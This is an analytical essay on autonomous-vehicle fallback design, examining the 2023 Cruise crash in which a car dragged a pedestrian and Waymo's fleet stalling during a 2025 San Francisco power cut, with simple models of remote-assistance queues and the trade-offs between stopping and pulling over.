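At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events from the Cruise car's data.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
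| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel sensors triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

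According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed to avoid hitting her, and a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. Koopman is more critical, because the car had tracked her up to the first collision and did not treat that collision as a danger. The fallback failed later, after the car had hit her.

After a collision, Cruise's software selected a response based on the kind of object involved and the part of the car that was hit. It located the impact using tracking data from the moments before. The lidars' view of the pedestrian was largely blocked, and they detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It responded to side impacts by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

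The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept it as a place to stop and drove on to find another. The car reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Losing the pedestrian's classification didn't affect the choice of response, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The fallback worked as designed, but for a different situation from the one the car was in.

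This limits the case for giving a machine several fallback policies, as Kim and colleagues do, because the monitor needs accurate information about the state to use the extra policies well. The Cruise car would have remained stationary if its only response had been an emergency stop. The option of pulling over made the outcome worse because the software selected it using the same tracking data that had just lost the pedestrian.

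The car eventually stopped because of different evidence, a mismatch between its wheel sensors. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, and the resulting mismatch put the car into a degraded state. *RSimplex* similarly detects that a machine isn't moving as expected without identifying the cause. Koopman notes that without the mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. But the second fallback slowed the car gradually and took three seconds. At the average braking force of the first stop, 0.44 g, a car travelling at 7.7 mph would stop in about 0.8 seconds and 4.5 feet.

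Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, since a short delay to traffic is acceptable after a collision. The argument holds even if trapped pedestrians are very rare. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a minute, moving off without a check is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The chance can hardly be that low when the car has just hit an object it treats as a possible person.

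### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software that detects collisions and chooses the car's response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report*, dated 2 November 2023, covers 950 units and estimates that all had the defect. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that the software pulled the car out of traffic after many collisions and kept it stationary after others. In a separate summary, NHTSA warned that moving after a crash could injure someone or cause another collision.

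Cruise updated its supervised test cars and had to update the driverless ones before returning them to service. The recall corrects how the car chooses between two fallbacks without ruling out either. The defect, as NHTSA quotes it, is that the car might pull over when a pullover was "not the desired" response, so an updated car could still pull over after other collisions. NHTSA's summary doesn't describe how the updated software tells these cases apart, so we can't judge from it how the new rule would handle another wrong estimate.

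California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, so the fleet needed the regulator's permission to return, regardless of what the individual cars could do.

### Many cars stopping for the same reason

Press Herald's *U.S. opens probe of Cruise robotaxi braking, clogging traffic* (2022) reports that 13 Cruise cars stopped on a major San Francisco road in June 2022, and that the city's transport agency described two more large blockages that August. Koopman suggests that criticism of such blockages may have influenced the decision to move cars quickly after a collision. This is speculation about the designers' motives, but it is plausible. If it is true, an attempt to reduce blockages helped create a different problem with the fallback.

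The larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power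 cuts.

A check can work in a small power cut and fail in a large one, as a simple model shows. Suppose 300 cars each need a confirmation after every five minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The staff can then keep only 100 cars moving. At any moment the other 200 are waiting, for about ten minutes each. If the cars needed a confirmation only every 20 minutes, they would send at most 15 requests a minute and the queue would almost disappear. With confirmations every five minutes, the company would need three times as many staff to keep up with the requests.

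This is hard to foresee from how the cars perform on ordinary days. If each of 300 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, three cars need it on average, and the chance that more than ten need it at once is about 0.03 per cent. A power cut makes many cars request help at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A fallback can pass every test on a single car and still fail for the fleet, because those tests leave out what the cars share, such as the streets, the remote staff and the reason for stopping.

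Smith, again for Stanford CIS, also observed that some of Waymo's stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused the service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, which avoided sending the whole fleet back into traffic at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, with power back in most of the city. Waiting for the cause to disappear before resuming service was cautious, but it meant that Waymo didn't test whether the cars could now cope with a large power cut.

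Waymo's main technical change is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also plans to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

Information about a power cut could make a confirmation less necessary, because a signal that looks dark is then more likely to be dark. Suppose that normally 1 signal in 10,000 is dark and the car's cameras misread 1 lit signal in 10,000 as dark. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it really is dark is only about 50 per cent. If a power cut has darkened a third of the signals, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. The information doesn't show whether drivers on the other road will take turns, though. If confirmations also protected against drivers who don't, having fewer of them would reduce delay but increase the risk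 at the crossing.

### Whether stopping is still the better default

Before Cruise's 2023 crash, a company spokesman defended stopping as a fallback in Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*. He said that a car that isn't extremely confident about moving turns on its hazard lights and comes to a safe stop, and that staff collect it if necessary. He also said such stoppages were rare and hadn't caused any crashes, but these claims are hard to assess without the number of stoppages.

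A stop can also shift the danger to other people. When NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised, it listed collisions with the stopped car and risks to stranded passengers among the hazards. It had three reports of crashes involving hard braking, with two injuries. Cruise replied that its cars had been responding to aggressive or erratic road users. Even a justified hard stop leaves the driver behind little time to react. At 25 mph, a car travels about 55 feet in the 1.5 seconds its driver may take to start braking.

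Better perception can reduce unnecessary stops without removing the fallback. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise recalled the software and updated it to reduce unexpected braking. It relied partly on Cruise's own data, which showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates.

The companies' overall crash records are weak evidence about the fallback. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. One injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, but its account of the power cut gives no crash figures. Even a low crash rate would mostly reflect ordinary driving, so it couldn't show whether stopping was better than pulling over when something went wrong.

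The 2023 crash supports stopping, because the dragging began when the car moved again after a stop. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. On slow city streets, stopping and waiting for a check is therefore the better response after a collision, when the car's picture of its surroundings is least reliable. The case for stopping is much weaker at a traffic light that has lost power, where nothing has hit the car and the harm from waiting grows with the number of cars waiting. On a fast road, stopping in the lane can be dangerous immediately.

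Better data on stops would make it easier to decide where each response is appropriate, but crash reports leave most stops out. NHTSA's 2022 count excluded reports of immobilised cars. San Francisco's transport agency learned of many such cases from emergency calls and police officers, so a car that blocked a quiet street for ten minutes might not appear in any public record. Waymo reports the 7,000 crossings but not how many confirmations its cars requested, how long they waited or how many stopped in a traffic lane. Those numbers would show how close the remote staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.
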